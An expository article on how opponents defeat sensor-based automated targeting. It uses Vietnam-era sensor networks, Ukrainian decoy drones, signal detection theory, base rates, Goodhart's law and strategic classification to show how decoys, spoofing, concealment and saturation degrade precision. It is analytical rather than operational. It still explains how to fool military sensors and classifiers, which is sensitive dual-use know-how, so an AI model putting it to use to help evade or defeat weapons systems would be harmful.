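# How adversaries defeat sensor-based automated targeting: decoys, spoofed signatures and the limits of detection systems

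## What a targeting sensor measures and how an opponent can exploit it

Automated military targeting systems use machines to do some or all of the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. Their sensors measure physical traces such as heat, sound or radar echoes, and software or people infer what produced them. During the Vietnam War, U.S. Army helicopters carried a "people sniffer", a chemical detector intended to find hidden soldiers by the ammonia in human sweat. Enemy troops learned of the device and hung up buckets of mud and urine as decoys, as Reid Kirby recounts in Army Chemical Review (2007).

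A sensor recognises an object by its signature, a measurable trace such as engine noise, heat or a radar echo. No instrument measures "enemy soldier" or "military truck" directly, so every system of this kind depends on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know. Ammonia in the air, for example, was used as a proxy for the presence of soldiers, but a bucket of urine also gives off ammonia, and a reading does not show which of them caused it. An opponent who finds out which proxy a system uses can hide it, counterfeit it, or produce more of it than the system can handle.

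### From signal to strike

Seven steps lead from a truck on a road to an air force's claim to have destroyed it: a physical signal, a measurement, a threshold or classifier, a label, a decision, a weapon, and an assessment of the damage. All seven were part of Igloo White, the network of some 20,000 battery-powered sensors that the United States laid between 1966 and 1971 along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) describes how it worked.

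A truck engine makes noise and shakes the ground, and a sensor converts some part of these physical signals into a measurement. On the trail, microphones parachuted from aircraft into the jungle canopy could pick up a vehicle from more than 1,000 yards away. A seismic sensor shaped like a lawn dart, which buried itself on landing, could detect vehicles up to 109 yards away and people up to 33 yards away.

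A targeting system needs a rule for interpreting its sensor's measurements. The rule may be a threshold, a level above which a reading counts, or a classifier, which sorts readings into categories. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, uses the landmine as its simplest example. A spring compresses under load, and the mine explodes if the load exceeds roughly 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine can work the same way with a higher threshold, 150 kilograms in the paper's illustration. The paper calls such a set of conditions a "target profile". A weight threshold is easy to understand, but Article 36 points out that when machine learning has produced the rule, a person may be unable to work out which features trigger it, and objects that trigger it wrongly may look nothing like the target to a human.

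The rule assigns a label, such as "truck", "soldier" or "incoming missile", and at this step the proxy replaces the target. Everything earlier in the chain can be true even while an opponent is cheating, since the ground really did shake and there really was ammonia in the air. The label is the first claim that goes beyond the measurement, and everyone further along works from it. Engineers choose the proxy much earlier, when they decide what to measure, but their choice takes effect here. Article 36 writes that the weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

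The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which the senses or "sensor-derived signatures" can reveal, from its functional ones, meaning what the target does and how important it is to the enemy. Observers can seldom see function directly, and reaching plausible conclusions about it may take a good deal of speculation. For example, a sensor can correctly identify a truck without showing what the truck is used for.

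Aircraft circling over the trail relayed the readings to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts looked for patterns that showed a convoy's position, speed and direction. Air controllers in Laos then passed the target to pilots. Rosenau cites one estimate that it took an average of five minutes from acquiring a target to dropping bombs. People on the ground sometimes asked for a second sign before acting. The wartime reporter Deepe wrote in *Article on the people sniffer* that a "hot reading" together with gunfire from below was generally enough for American troops to land and sweep an area.

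The trail sensors detected trucks by sound rather than sight, as the Air Force general William Evans explained in 1971. They could not fix each truck's exact position, so aircraft covered the whole zone with area munitions.

Damage assessment, the last step in targeting, also relies on a proxy. A pilot who sees flames after an attack infers that a truck is burning. North Vietnamese troops strewed petrol-soaked rags along the trail so that pilots would believe they had hit something real. This deception corrupts the attacker's records, although it comes too late to protect trucks from the attack itself. An air force that counts fires as destroyed trucks will keep trusting the sensors that led it there.

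### Telling real targets from everything else

Ground truth is independent knowledge of what was really there, which is needed to check whether a sensor's label was right. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none, whatever the cause. Discrimination is the ability to tell real targets from decoys and other objects that give similar signals.

Detecting something and telling it apart from other things are separate abilities, and a sensor can be good at one and poor at the other. The CIA describes a Vietnam-era seismic device, about ten centimetres long and disguised as tiger droppings, that monitored movement up to 300 metres away by counting vibrations, whether they came from people, vehicles or animals. A common remedy is sensor fusion, combining several sensors so that a target must match more than one signature. On the trail, American teams often placed a seismic sensor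 together with a magnetic one. A water buffalo would trigger only the seismic sensor because it contains no steel, and Rosenau credits such pairings with reducing false alarms. Fusion also makes deception harder, since a decoy has to produce both signals. Detection theory can be used to calculate how fast false alarms swamp real detections when targets are rare.

### Four ways to defeat the chain

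Concealment, most familiar as camouflage, weakens or covers a real target's signature so that the sensor misses it. Where the Ho Chi Minh Trail lay open to the sky, North Vietnamese transport troops wove treetops together into trellises and transplanted greenery to replace what they had cut. By North Vietnam's account, they had camouflaged nearly 2,000 of the trail's 12,000 miles by the end of the war. Concealment that works against one kind of sensor may not work against another. A trellis hides a road from a camera but does very little to muffle engine noise, which is one reason the Americans turned to microphones.

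A decoy is an object or emission that produces the signature of a target that is not there, with inflatable tanks the standard example. High-end inflatable tanks cost between $10,000 and $100,000 each, according to a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine who now runs a decoy company and wrote about deception in War on the Rocks in autumn 2026. A decoy needs to resemble the real target only in the respects the sensor measures. North Vietnamese troops, for example, apparently played tape recordings of trucks to deceive microphones. This was also spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal so that it reports something untrue.

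An opponent can also leave the real target in plain view but alter it so that the other side misidentifies it. The people-sniffer crews did this. Enemy soldiers had learned to hold fire when a sniffer helicopter came over, because its sensor could detect fumes from gunfire. They normally shot at helicopters spraying herbicide, so the sniffer crews sometimes fitted fake spray bars to their aircraft to provoke the gunfire they needed, according to Army Chemical Review. The crews were deceiving people, but the method also works against software. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output.

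Saturation means presenting more apparent targets than a system can examine or attack. Since 2024 Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones, some foam and some wooden, into Ukraine alongside armed ones, with a reflector that gives them a radar echo close to that of the armed type. According to the War on the Rocks article, which relies on press reports for these figures, the unarmed drones make up half of the swarms and cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Unlike a single decoy, a large number of decoys can succeed without being convincing if sorting them out takes more time and attention than the defender has.

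These methods overlap in practice. The foam drones are decoys that Russia uses for saturation, and a camouflaged gun next to an inflatable one combines concealment with a lure. The categories are still useful because they produce different errors. Concealment causes missed targets, decoys cause false alarms, and altered targets are detected but mislabeled. Saturation can defeat a system even when it labels everything correctly.

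### Jamming and honest error

A jammer floods a radio link or radar receiver with noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable, whereas deception supplies a usable but misleading signal. Maksym Zhorin, a Ukrainian deputy commander, claimed that electronic warfare equipment helped to disrupt or suppress around 20,000 Russian drones in September 2026, during a Ukrainian attack called Operation Vivaldi. War on the Rocks repeats his figure. An operator whose screen goes blank usually knows that something is wrong and can switch to another source, but a convincing fake convoy gives no such warning. Physical sabotage, like jamming, cuts off the signal. North Vietnamese soldiers did this when they shot sensors out of the trees or removed their batteries, and they used deception when they played truck noises to the sensors.

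Sensors can produce false readings even when no opponent is trying to deceive them. The people sniffer, which the U.S. Army used to find enemy soldiers by chemical traces such as those from urine, descended from a Navy device that detected submarines by their diesel exhaust. Patrol crews using the Navy device sometimes followed a trail for hours and found a cargo ship. The Army's first version, a backpack with an air intake on the end of a rifle, registered the scent of the soldier carrying it as the enemy's. The helicopter version did not reliably distinguish an occupied camp from a recently abandoned one, because the traces stayed in the air for many hours. In *Sniffer Missions*, the veteran Elgin recalls that monkeys and water buffalo could also set off the detector, though this is one man's recollection, told partly as a joke.

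A buffalo and a bucket of urine left as a decoy may look identical in a log of sensor readings. Without ground truth, nobody can tell how many false alarms were caused by deception, so it is easy to blame an opponent for errors the sensor would have made anyway. A trial in similar terrain should give a fair idea of how often buffalo will trigger the sensor, because they don't adapt to it. The rate of deception is harder to predict because it depends on what an opponent has learned and thinks is worth the effort, and it can change within weeks of a system's arrival.

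### What "automated" covers

In the Igloo White sensor network, machines collected and processed the readings, and human commanders decided whether to attack. Much current military software also informs human decisions about attacks. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls such tools decision-support systems and notes that a person always makes at least one decision between their output and the use of force.

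Human review protects against a false label only if the reviewer has information besides the label. NATO doctrine calls for "positive identification", a check just before an attack, by eye, electronic means or otherwise, that the object is the approved target. Pilots over the Ho Chi Minh Trail often could not make this check because closed jungle canopy blocked their view. Sari adds that automation may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the machine has proposed. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI-driven systems until new international rules are in place.

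When a weapon chooses its own target, no person checks the sensor's classification before the weapon attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants treaty limits on such weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as systems that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further human intervention, based on sensor readings and a generalised target profile. Mines meet this definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships against missiles since 1980. Militaries have mostly confined these weapons to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians.

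The ICRC leaves out weapons that lock on to a target a person has already picked. That distinction is sensible for the law but matters less for the study of deception, because a heat-seeking missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular aircraft still steers by heat, and a hotter object can draw it away.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and labels military objects in sensor data. Project Maven, a U.S. Defense Department programme, applies image-recognition software of this kind to drone video and satellite pictures and passes the results to human analysts. A loitering munition could carry similar software and act on the results itself. The software uses a pattern of pixels as a proxy for the target. Such a pattern is harder to describe than a weight or a temperature, so users have more difficulty knowing the software's weak points.

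### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on how well deception works is uneven. Detection theory can prove what follows from given error rates, but the rates have to come from elsewhere. Wartime records, such as those of the trail network, cover years of operations against a determined opponent, with little ground truth to check them against. Controlled tests provide ground truth but don't involve a real opponent. In 1967, for example, the Stanford scientist John Baldeschwieler had the people sniffer flown over known releases of ammonia, which nobody had done before. Post-war surveys, which compare an air force's claims with the wreckage on the ground, establish some of what happened, but only later and from sites that the other side may have cleared.

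Weapon trials test real torpedoes, missiles and interceptors against decoys, but the testers choose the decoys and often know their design. Laboratory experiments on machine-learning models give the most exact error counts, but usually use images that are less cluttered than a real battlefield. Battlefield reports cover current equipment and a live opponent, but they tend to come from people who support one side in the war or have a product to sell.

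At Pokrovsk in January 2025, a War on the Rocks contributor made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed enemy soldiers coming out to search it. He saw the false signal deceive people. He proposes that decoys would have a comparable effect on automated classifiers, but writes that this is "not an observed result", since outsiders cannot see what those classifiers decide.

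## Detection theory and the effect of decoys

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding whether a measurement came from the thing one is looking for or from something else. Much of the early work came from radar researchers in the 1940s, who had to tell faint echoes from the electrical noise in their receivers. With a few additions, their method also estimates how much decoys degrade a targeting system and how much of that loss a second sensor can recover.

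### Two curves and a threshold

A microphone beside a road gives one number, the loudness, at each reading. On an empty road the number varies with wind, rain, animals and the microphone's own circuits, and a plot of many readings makes a bell-shaped curve around some low value. Readings with a truck nearby make a second curve around a higher value, also spread out because trucks differ and pass at different distances. The two curves overlap, and a reading from the overlap could come from a quiet truck or a gust of wind.

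The operator therefore sets a threshold and treats every reading above it as a truck. The detection rate is the share of trucks that give a reading above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty stretches that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Fehlner (1963), in *Improved Data for the Classical Determination of Radar Detection Range*, illustrated the effect on false alarms with a trace of pure radar noise. The noise crossed the lowest of three thresholds seven times, the middle one five times and the highest twice.

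How strict the threshold should be depends on the consequences of an error. In one of Fehlner's examples, a radar has about seven chances in a billion of a false alarm at each opportunity, but opportunities come so fast that there is an even chance of at least one false alarm in under three hours. Fehlner explains that designers usually set very strict thresholds for search radars because crews waste time reacting to false detections. A radar that is already tracking an object can use a looser threshold.

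Both rates improve together only if the gap between the curves widens relative to their spread. Engineers measure this gap in standard deviations. If the two curves have the same bell shape, a sensor that detects 90% of trucks and gives false alarms on 2% of empty road has a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations, which is quite good.

Fehlner listed decoys among the things that can camouflage a target, but his calculations covered only electrical noise, which an engineer can measure in advance and expect to stay much the same. A decoy adds a third curve, and the opponent can partly choose where it lies. *A Decision-Theory Approach to Missile Defense*, published in the journal Operations Research in 1963, considers a warhead hidden in a cloud of decoys. The defender gets one imperfect measurement of each object, and warhead and decoy readings follow different distributions. The paper works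 out how to maximise the chance of hitting the warhead, first when the objects arrive one after another and then when they all appear together. Anyone applying such a method needs a fair idea of what decoy readings look like, and an opponent will try to change those readings.

### Precision when targets are rare

The detection and false-alarm rates describe the sensor. A pilot deciding whether to bomb needs another number, the chance that an alarm comes from a truck. Over many alarms this is the system's precision, the share of its reported targets that are real. Bayes' rule gives it:

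P(truck | alarm) = P(truck) × P(alarm | truck) ÷ P(alarm)

The upright bar means "given", so P(alarm | truck) is the detection rate. P(alarm) covers alarms from every cause, so it equals P(truck) × detection rate + P(no truck) × false-alarm rate.

Precision therefore depends on how common trucks are (the base rate), and people tend to forget this. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, used for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because there are so many healthy people that the errors among them far outnumber the real cases.

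Axelsson mainly discusses software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumes a small installation that writes a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If the software flags all 20 and one in every 100,000 innocent entries, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is about 66%. With 100 false alarms a day and two real intrusions, precision is about 2%. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, lowering precision only from 66% to 58% at the lower false-alarm rate. Axelsson believes a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if precision were low, even with time to check every one.

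Computer intruders are naturally rare. The trucks a targeting system looks for are usually rare on a large road network too, so the system may have poor precision even before the opponent tries to deceive it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an air force watches 1,000 road segments, 50 of which hold a truck. Its sensor detects 90% of the trucks and gives false alarms on 2% of the 950 empty segments. That makes 45 true alarms and 19 false ones, so precision is 45 out of 64, or about 70%.

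The opponent now puts decoys on 100 of the empty segments, and each decoy triggers the sensor 80% of the time. The decoys cause 80 false alarms, and the 850 segments that are still empty cause 17. Each decoy therefore causes as many false alarms as 40 empty segments. The air force sees 142 alarms, up from 64. Only 45 of the 142 are trucks, so precision has fallen to 32%.

Suppose the air force can make 60 strikes, sends each one to a different alarm chosen at random, and destroys any truck it finds there. It could expect to destroy about 42 trucks before the decoys went out and 19 afterwards. The sensor works as well as before: it still detects 45 of the 50 trucks, and a trial with real trucks and empty road would again show a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

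*Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys* (Operations Research, 1968) gives general equations for situations in which an attacker has to assign weapons after imperfectly sorting real targets from decoys. The chance that a real target survives depends on the numbers of real targets and decoys, how well the attacker can tell them apart, and how effective the attacker's missiles are.

### Adding a second sensor

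A second sensor that responds to a different signature can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same rates on trucks and empty road as the first sensor, its errors are independent of the first sensor's, and an alarm counts only when both fire, then an empty segment will cause a false alarm only 4 times in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02). Ordinary false alarms practically disappear. But a truck must also trigger both sensors, which happens only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). On average, the air force now detects 40.5 of the 50 trucks and misses 9.5, up from 5 with one sensor.

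The second sensor's effect on decoys depends on how well they copy the signature it detects. If they trigger it 10% of the time, about 8 decoys get past both sensors and precision recovers to 83%. If they trigger it 80% of the time, 64 get past and precision is 39%.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Trucks missed | Expected hits from 60 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no decoys | 45 | 19 | 70% | 5 | 42 |
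| One sensor, 100 decoys | 45 | 97 | 32% | 5 | 19 |
| Two sensors, decoys trigger the second 10% of the time | 40.5 | 8.3 | 83% | 9.5 | 40.5 |
| Two sensors, decoys trigger the second 80% of the time | 40.5 | 64.3 | 39% | 9.5 | 23 |

In the last row, the air force has bought a second set of sensors and misses almost twice as many trucks, but gets only about four more hits. Fusion helps only to the extent that the second signature is hard to copy. On the Ho Chi Minh Trail, for example, a decoy would often have had to trigger both a seismic and a magnetic sensor.

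Assuming independence overstates the two-sensor system's performance. If every decoy that triggers the first sensor also triggers the second, all 80 pass both and precision is 34%, hardly better than with one sensor. Independence can fail for real trucks too. A truck parked with its engine off makes no noise and doesn't shake the ground, so a microphone and a seismic sensor will both miss it.

The air force could instead count an alarm when either sensor fires. With decoys that trigger the second sensor 10% of the time, it would detect 49.5 of the 50 trucks on average, with a precision of 30%. This rule works better against an opponent who relies on concealment, but worse against one who uses decoys. If an opponent uses both methods, no setting works well against both.

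### When a decoy is worth its price

The analysis so far assumes that the opponent puts out 100 decoys regardless of what they cost or achieve. A real opponent would choose the number, and might change it after the air force changed its sensors. In a brief for the RAND Corporation, Mesic and Hamilton (2004) treat attacks on air defences, supply traffic and mobile missile launchers as a two-player game, because the success of such attacks often depends on the adversary's decisions and an intelligent adversary will behave differently under different levels of threat.

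A cost exchange compares what each side spends and loses. In the example with one sensor, 100 decoys save about 23 trucks from the 60 strikes, so they pay for themselves if each costs less than about 23% of a loaded truck. The first ten decoys save between four and five trucks, while the last ten save about one, because by then the air force is already wasting most of its bombs.

The effect of the decoys also depends on how many bombs the air force has. With 142 it could hit every alarm, and the decoys would not save any truck that the sensor had detected, but they would still force the air force to use 78 more bombs. Whether that is a good trade for the opponent depends on the price of a bomb and what else the air force could have done with it. Russia's foam drones are far cheaper than a Western interceptor missile, but a defender may still be right to fire the missile, because an incoming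 drone could be carrying explosives and do damage if it got through.

Decoys also compete with other protection for the same money. *False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models a defender who divides resources between making false targets and shielding one valuable object, and an attacker who cannot tell the real target from the false ones and decides how many to attack. *Is it wise to protect false targets?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2011) describes how an attacker can counter decoys without a better sensor. If false targets take much less effort to destroy than real ones, the attacker can often do better by striking twice, first with minimal effort to destroy as many decoys as possible, then with all remaining resources against whatever survived. An inflatable tank that collapses at the first hit is vulnerable to this, and making it sturdier raises its price.

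### Decoys the attacker knows about

Decoys can protect real targets even when the attacker knows they are in use, as long as the attacker can't tell which objects are decoys. Suppose that destroying a truck is worth twice what a strike costs. At a precision of 70%, each strike returns about 1.4 times its cost on average, and the air force should attack. At 32%, it returns about 0.6 times its cost, and an air force with no better information should stop. If it stops, all 50 trucks survive, compared with 31 if it had not known about the decoys and had kept bombing. An opponent may therefore gain by revealing that some of the trucks are fake.

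Commanders are less likely to hesitate when the target is very valuable. If destroying the truck were worth four strikes, a 32% chance of destroying it would still justify bombing. A commander who weighs the risk of killing civilians or revealing an aircraft's position, as well as the price of the bomb, will stop sooner.

*A Duel Involving False Targets*, published in Operations Research in 1969, models this choice as a game. A defender with a limited number of weapons meets false targets over time and classifies some of them as real. The real attacker chooses when to strike. Firing back improves the defender's chance of surviving an attack, but every weapon fired at a false target leaves one fewer for the real attack. The side with the sensor is the defender here, as in missile defence, but an air force hunting trucks faces the same difficulty.

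Computer security researchers use signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and decides how to act. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), the sender is a defender running either a real server or a fake one, and the receiver is the attacker. If real and fake objects always send the same signal, the signal carries no information and the receiver can rely only on the base rate. With 50 real trucks and 100 perfect decoys, any apparent truck has a one-in-three chance of being real.

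An obvious response to an uncertain detection is to wait for more information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for doing this in computer networks, where acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting is riskier for an air force, because a truck may drive away in the hour before a second look, whereas a computer user will probably still be there the next day.

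These models assume players who calculate well. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) cautions that they are useful only to the extent that they capture real features of the situation. There is little evidence about how people actually respond. *Friend or Faux*, by researchers at the U.S. National Security Agency, describes deception as a way to make intruders waste time and effort, but it rests on pilot studies and largely argues for better measures of whether deception works. Game theory can't establish how often bomber crews hold their fire because they suspect a decoy, which would require military records.

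### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, in the sense of a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. Its formal model resembles a detection problem, in which a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and selects every case where M reaches a threshold. For the air force, G is whether a truck is present and M is how loud the sound is.

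Three of the mechanisms can occur without an opponent. In the regressional kind, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting the highest readings also selects for noise. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal kind, a relationship that held under ordinary conditions fails at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits. In the causal kind, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship, for example by building so many windmills in one place that the wind there changes.

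In the adversarial kind, a second agent with different goals knows or anticipates the measure and acts accordingly. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the measure has another cause besides the goal. The regulator overlooked this cause because it was constant or out of sight, and the agent now changes it. For example, loudness was a good proxy for trucks only as long as nobody put loudspeakers in the jungle. The model comes from their account of the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. In that story the reward creates the motive to cheat, whereas an army under air attack already has one.

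Manheim and Garrabrant use a single measure for simplicity and note that several measures together behave similarly, which fits the fusion result above. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) later listed "input spoofing and filtering" as a separate way for systems with several parties to fail.

Relying more heavily on a corrupted measure can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how often very large gaps occur. Their proofs concern unlimited optimisation, but the road example shows something similar. An air force with too many false alarms might raise its threshold. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width and the decoys are a little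 quieter than trucks, as a trigger rate of 80% implies, raising the threshold by one standard deviation increases precision from 32% to 41%, but the air force then misses nearly 20 trucks instead of 5.

If the decoys are one standard deviation louder than the trucks, precision starts at 28%. It falls to 25% when the air force raises the threshold by one standard deviation, and to 16% after a second such increase, because each increase rejects a larger share of the trucks than of the decoys.

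### The cost of faking a signal

Computer scientists have studied the same contest under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may alter an input at some cost before the Jury classifies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so altering the input is worthwhile only if the cost is less than 2. In the paper's main example, a school knows that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books in admissions. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads.

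The strategic maximum is the best accuracy that any rule can reach after the Contestant has responded, and it depends on what faking costs. If fakes are cheap enough, even a Jury that knows the true label of every case can't publish a rule that classifies them reliably, and more training data will not help. Hardt and colleagues show that, for simple kinds of cost, the Jury does best by setting a threshold on what an input costs to produce and raising it to allow for the cheating that the Contestant will find worthwhile. Where there are several ways to cheat, each with its own cost, the best rule sets a threshold for each and requires an input to pass them all. This is much like requiring two sensors to fire, so the result gives that practice some formal support.

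Targeting differs from the school example in two important ways. Good students will work to meet a higher standard, so the school can raise it without losing many of them. Truck drivers don't want to be recognised, so an air force that raises its threshold misses more trucks. The Jury also knows the Contestant's costs, while an air force has to guess what a decoy costs to make.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They made rough estimates of how much changing each feature of a post would hurt a spammer. Making a message longer does a spammer almost no harm, but removing the link or phone number defeats the message's purpose. Their method did better than a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of cheating, including when they deliberately gave it somewhat inaccurate estimates. In one experiment in *Strategic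 Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier that ignored cheating fell from 81% accuracy to about 54%, where guessing would have scored 50%. A method that correctly anticipated the cheating got back to about 80%. In both papers the researchers calculated how cheats would respond, so the results depend on cheats behaving that way.

Parents who buy schoolbooks are faking a good sign, as a decoy does, while a spammer who deletes a link is concealing a bad one. Engine noise is hard to conceal because a truck has to run its engine to be useful, but it is easy to fake with a tape recorder. A signal resists both methods only if the opponent can't suppress it without making the real target useless and can't produce it without owning something close to the real target. A heavy load moving down a road comes closer to this than engine noise does, because a truck has to carry a load to deliver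 anything, and a decoy that could haul several tons would be more or less a real truck.

Instead of choosing a better signal, a designer could keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy robust, since information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A targeting system's decisions are hard to keep secret, because an opponent can put out different kinds of decoy and see which ones get bombed.

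### Would better sensors end the problem?

A better sensor can often distinguish a particular decoy from a real target, but only if the improvement is in telling the two apart. Suppose a sensor detects every truck and never false-alarms on an empty road, but decoys still trigger it 80% of the time. It gives 50 true alarms and 80 false ones, a precision of 38%. This sensor is perfect by the usual two measures, yet its precision is less than seven percentage points higher than the original sensor's, because 80 of the original 97 false alarms came from decoys and only 17 from empty road.

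Finer measurement is more promising. In the bell-curve version of the example, trucks and empty road are 3.3 standard deviations apart, but trucks and decoys are only 0.44 apart. Halving the spread of the readings, while still detecting 90% of trucks, raises precision from 32% to 41%. Reducing the spread to a tenth would exclude almost all the decoys. This only works if the spread comes from the sensor. If it comes from differences between the trucks themselves, a more accurate microphone won't reduce it, and the curves will overlap as before.

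A new kind of sensor can also defeat decoys without being perfect, by making effective ones too expensive. If a decoy good enough to trigger the sensor 80% of the time costs half as much as a truck, then 100 decoys cost as much as 50 trucks but save only 23. A sensible opponent would give them up, and might put the money into concealment or a cheaper decoy that works less often. The air force would still have a problem, though probably a smaller one. The objection is right that better sensors can defeat existing decoys, but it wrongly assumes that the opponent will keep using them.

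A better sensor also does not by itself reveal the number of decoys, which the air force needs to calculate its precision. In the one-sensor example, 100 decoys raised the number of alarms from 64 to 142. About 139 trucks and no decoys would also have produced 142. An air force that knew its sensor's tested error rates but did not know about the decoys would conclude that enemy traffic had almost tripled.

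## Wartime records of the sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Igloo White, the U.S. sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, began operating in late 1967 and supported seven bombing campaigns, called Commando Hunt, from autumn 1968 to spring 1972. For more than four years the U.S. Air Force used its readings to judge how many trucks were moving through southern Laos, and the North Vietnamese had good reason to distort them. American forces could seldom visit the places they had bombed, so they rarely learned what had been there. The surviving accounts are good sources on how the network operated and what the North Vietnamese tried against it, but they provide much weaker evidence of how often any trick worked.

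### From a sensor in the jungle to an air strike

The plan dates from 1966, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. He asked a group of 47 university scientists, known as the Jasons, whether a barrier could stop troops and supplies from moving south. They proposed one barrier across Vietnam against people and another in Laos against vehicles, made of mines and battery-powered sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the idea (*Igloo White*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). Only the electronic part went into full service.

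Aircraft dropped the sensors along known roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive and work. The most widely used was the ADSID, a dart-shaped seismic sensor 31 inches long with an antenna that looked like weed stalks. Microphones hung from the trees by their parachutes. They had a much longer range than seismic sensors and could pick up people up to 438 yards away, according to Rosenau. But with this longer range, a microphone picked up noise from every direction, and an analyst who did not know the local roads might fail to work out where it came from, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history.

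The first sensors had batteries that lasted about two weeks. Nobody could safely change them, so aircraft had to keep dropping new sensors. Early models transmitted continuously, but in October 1968 the Air Force introduced sensors that the control centre could switch on and off, or set to count vibrations without transmitting until it requested the total. These lasted about 15 days longer. To get the benefit, operators had to predict when trucks would move, and at first they were reluctant to switch sensors off for fear of missing something.

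The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled over the trail day and night to relay them. The first relay aircraft was a converted airliner with a crew of 17 or 18. In December 1970 a small single-engine plane took over. It was designed to fly by remote control, but it always carried a pilot on operations.

Two IBM 360/65 computers at the centre held maps of the trail and the position of each sensor. *Cuộc chiến tranh ngăn chặn bằng công nghệ cao của Mỹ* (Hoàng and Trương, 2026), an article by two historians at Hue University, describes how a convoy passing a string of sensors appeared on the analysts' screen as a row of dots that crept forward like a worm. The analysts used the convoy's progress to predict where it would be when aircraft arrived to bomb the zone, usually five minutes later but sometimes only two.

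According to Hoàng and Trương, a target counted as eliminated when the "worm", the line of light that showed its movement, disappeared from the screen. The worm would also have disappeared if the driver had stopped and switched off his engine.

Cost estimates differ, partly because they include different things. Nalty gives $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers, another $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and about $200 million a year to run the system. Rosenau's figure of roughly $1.7 billion for 1966 to 1971 is close to Nalty's for equipment. Rosenau also cites an estimate of about $1 billion a year for 1969 to 1972, which may include some of the bombing. Hoàng and Trương give $800 million a year, along with quantities such as 240 million mines and 19,200 acoustic sensors, but these numbers look more like a plan than a record of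 what the United States spent.

As production continued, the price of an ADSID sensor fell from an initial $2,145 to $975 in 1970 and $619 in spring 1972. A sensor that combined a seismic detector with a microphone cost $1,452.

### False alarms without an enemy

Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals set off the seismic sensors, and frogs were especially troublesome. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that identifying these false alarms was harder than detecting people and trucks, but it does not say how common they were.

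Placing sensors in strings helped operators recognize false alarms as well as cope with broken sensors. A frog next to one sensor affects only that sensor, while a truck on the road should set off each sensor in turn, at intervals that fit a truck's speed. Operators could also compare two kinds of measurement where seismic sensors were paired with magnetic ones or combined with microphones. When a combined device detected shaking, an operator could turn on its microphone and listen for engines.

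The sources disagree about who could listen to the microphones. Nalty describes operators at Nakhon Phanom switching them on to check a seismic alarm, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says that only the crews of the relay aircraft could hear them live. Both may be right for different years, since the equipment changed several times. Whoever was listening could probably dismiss thunder or frogs easily, but a good recording of a truck would be harder to dismiss.

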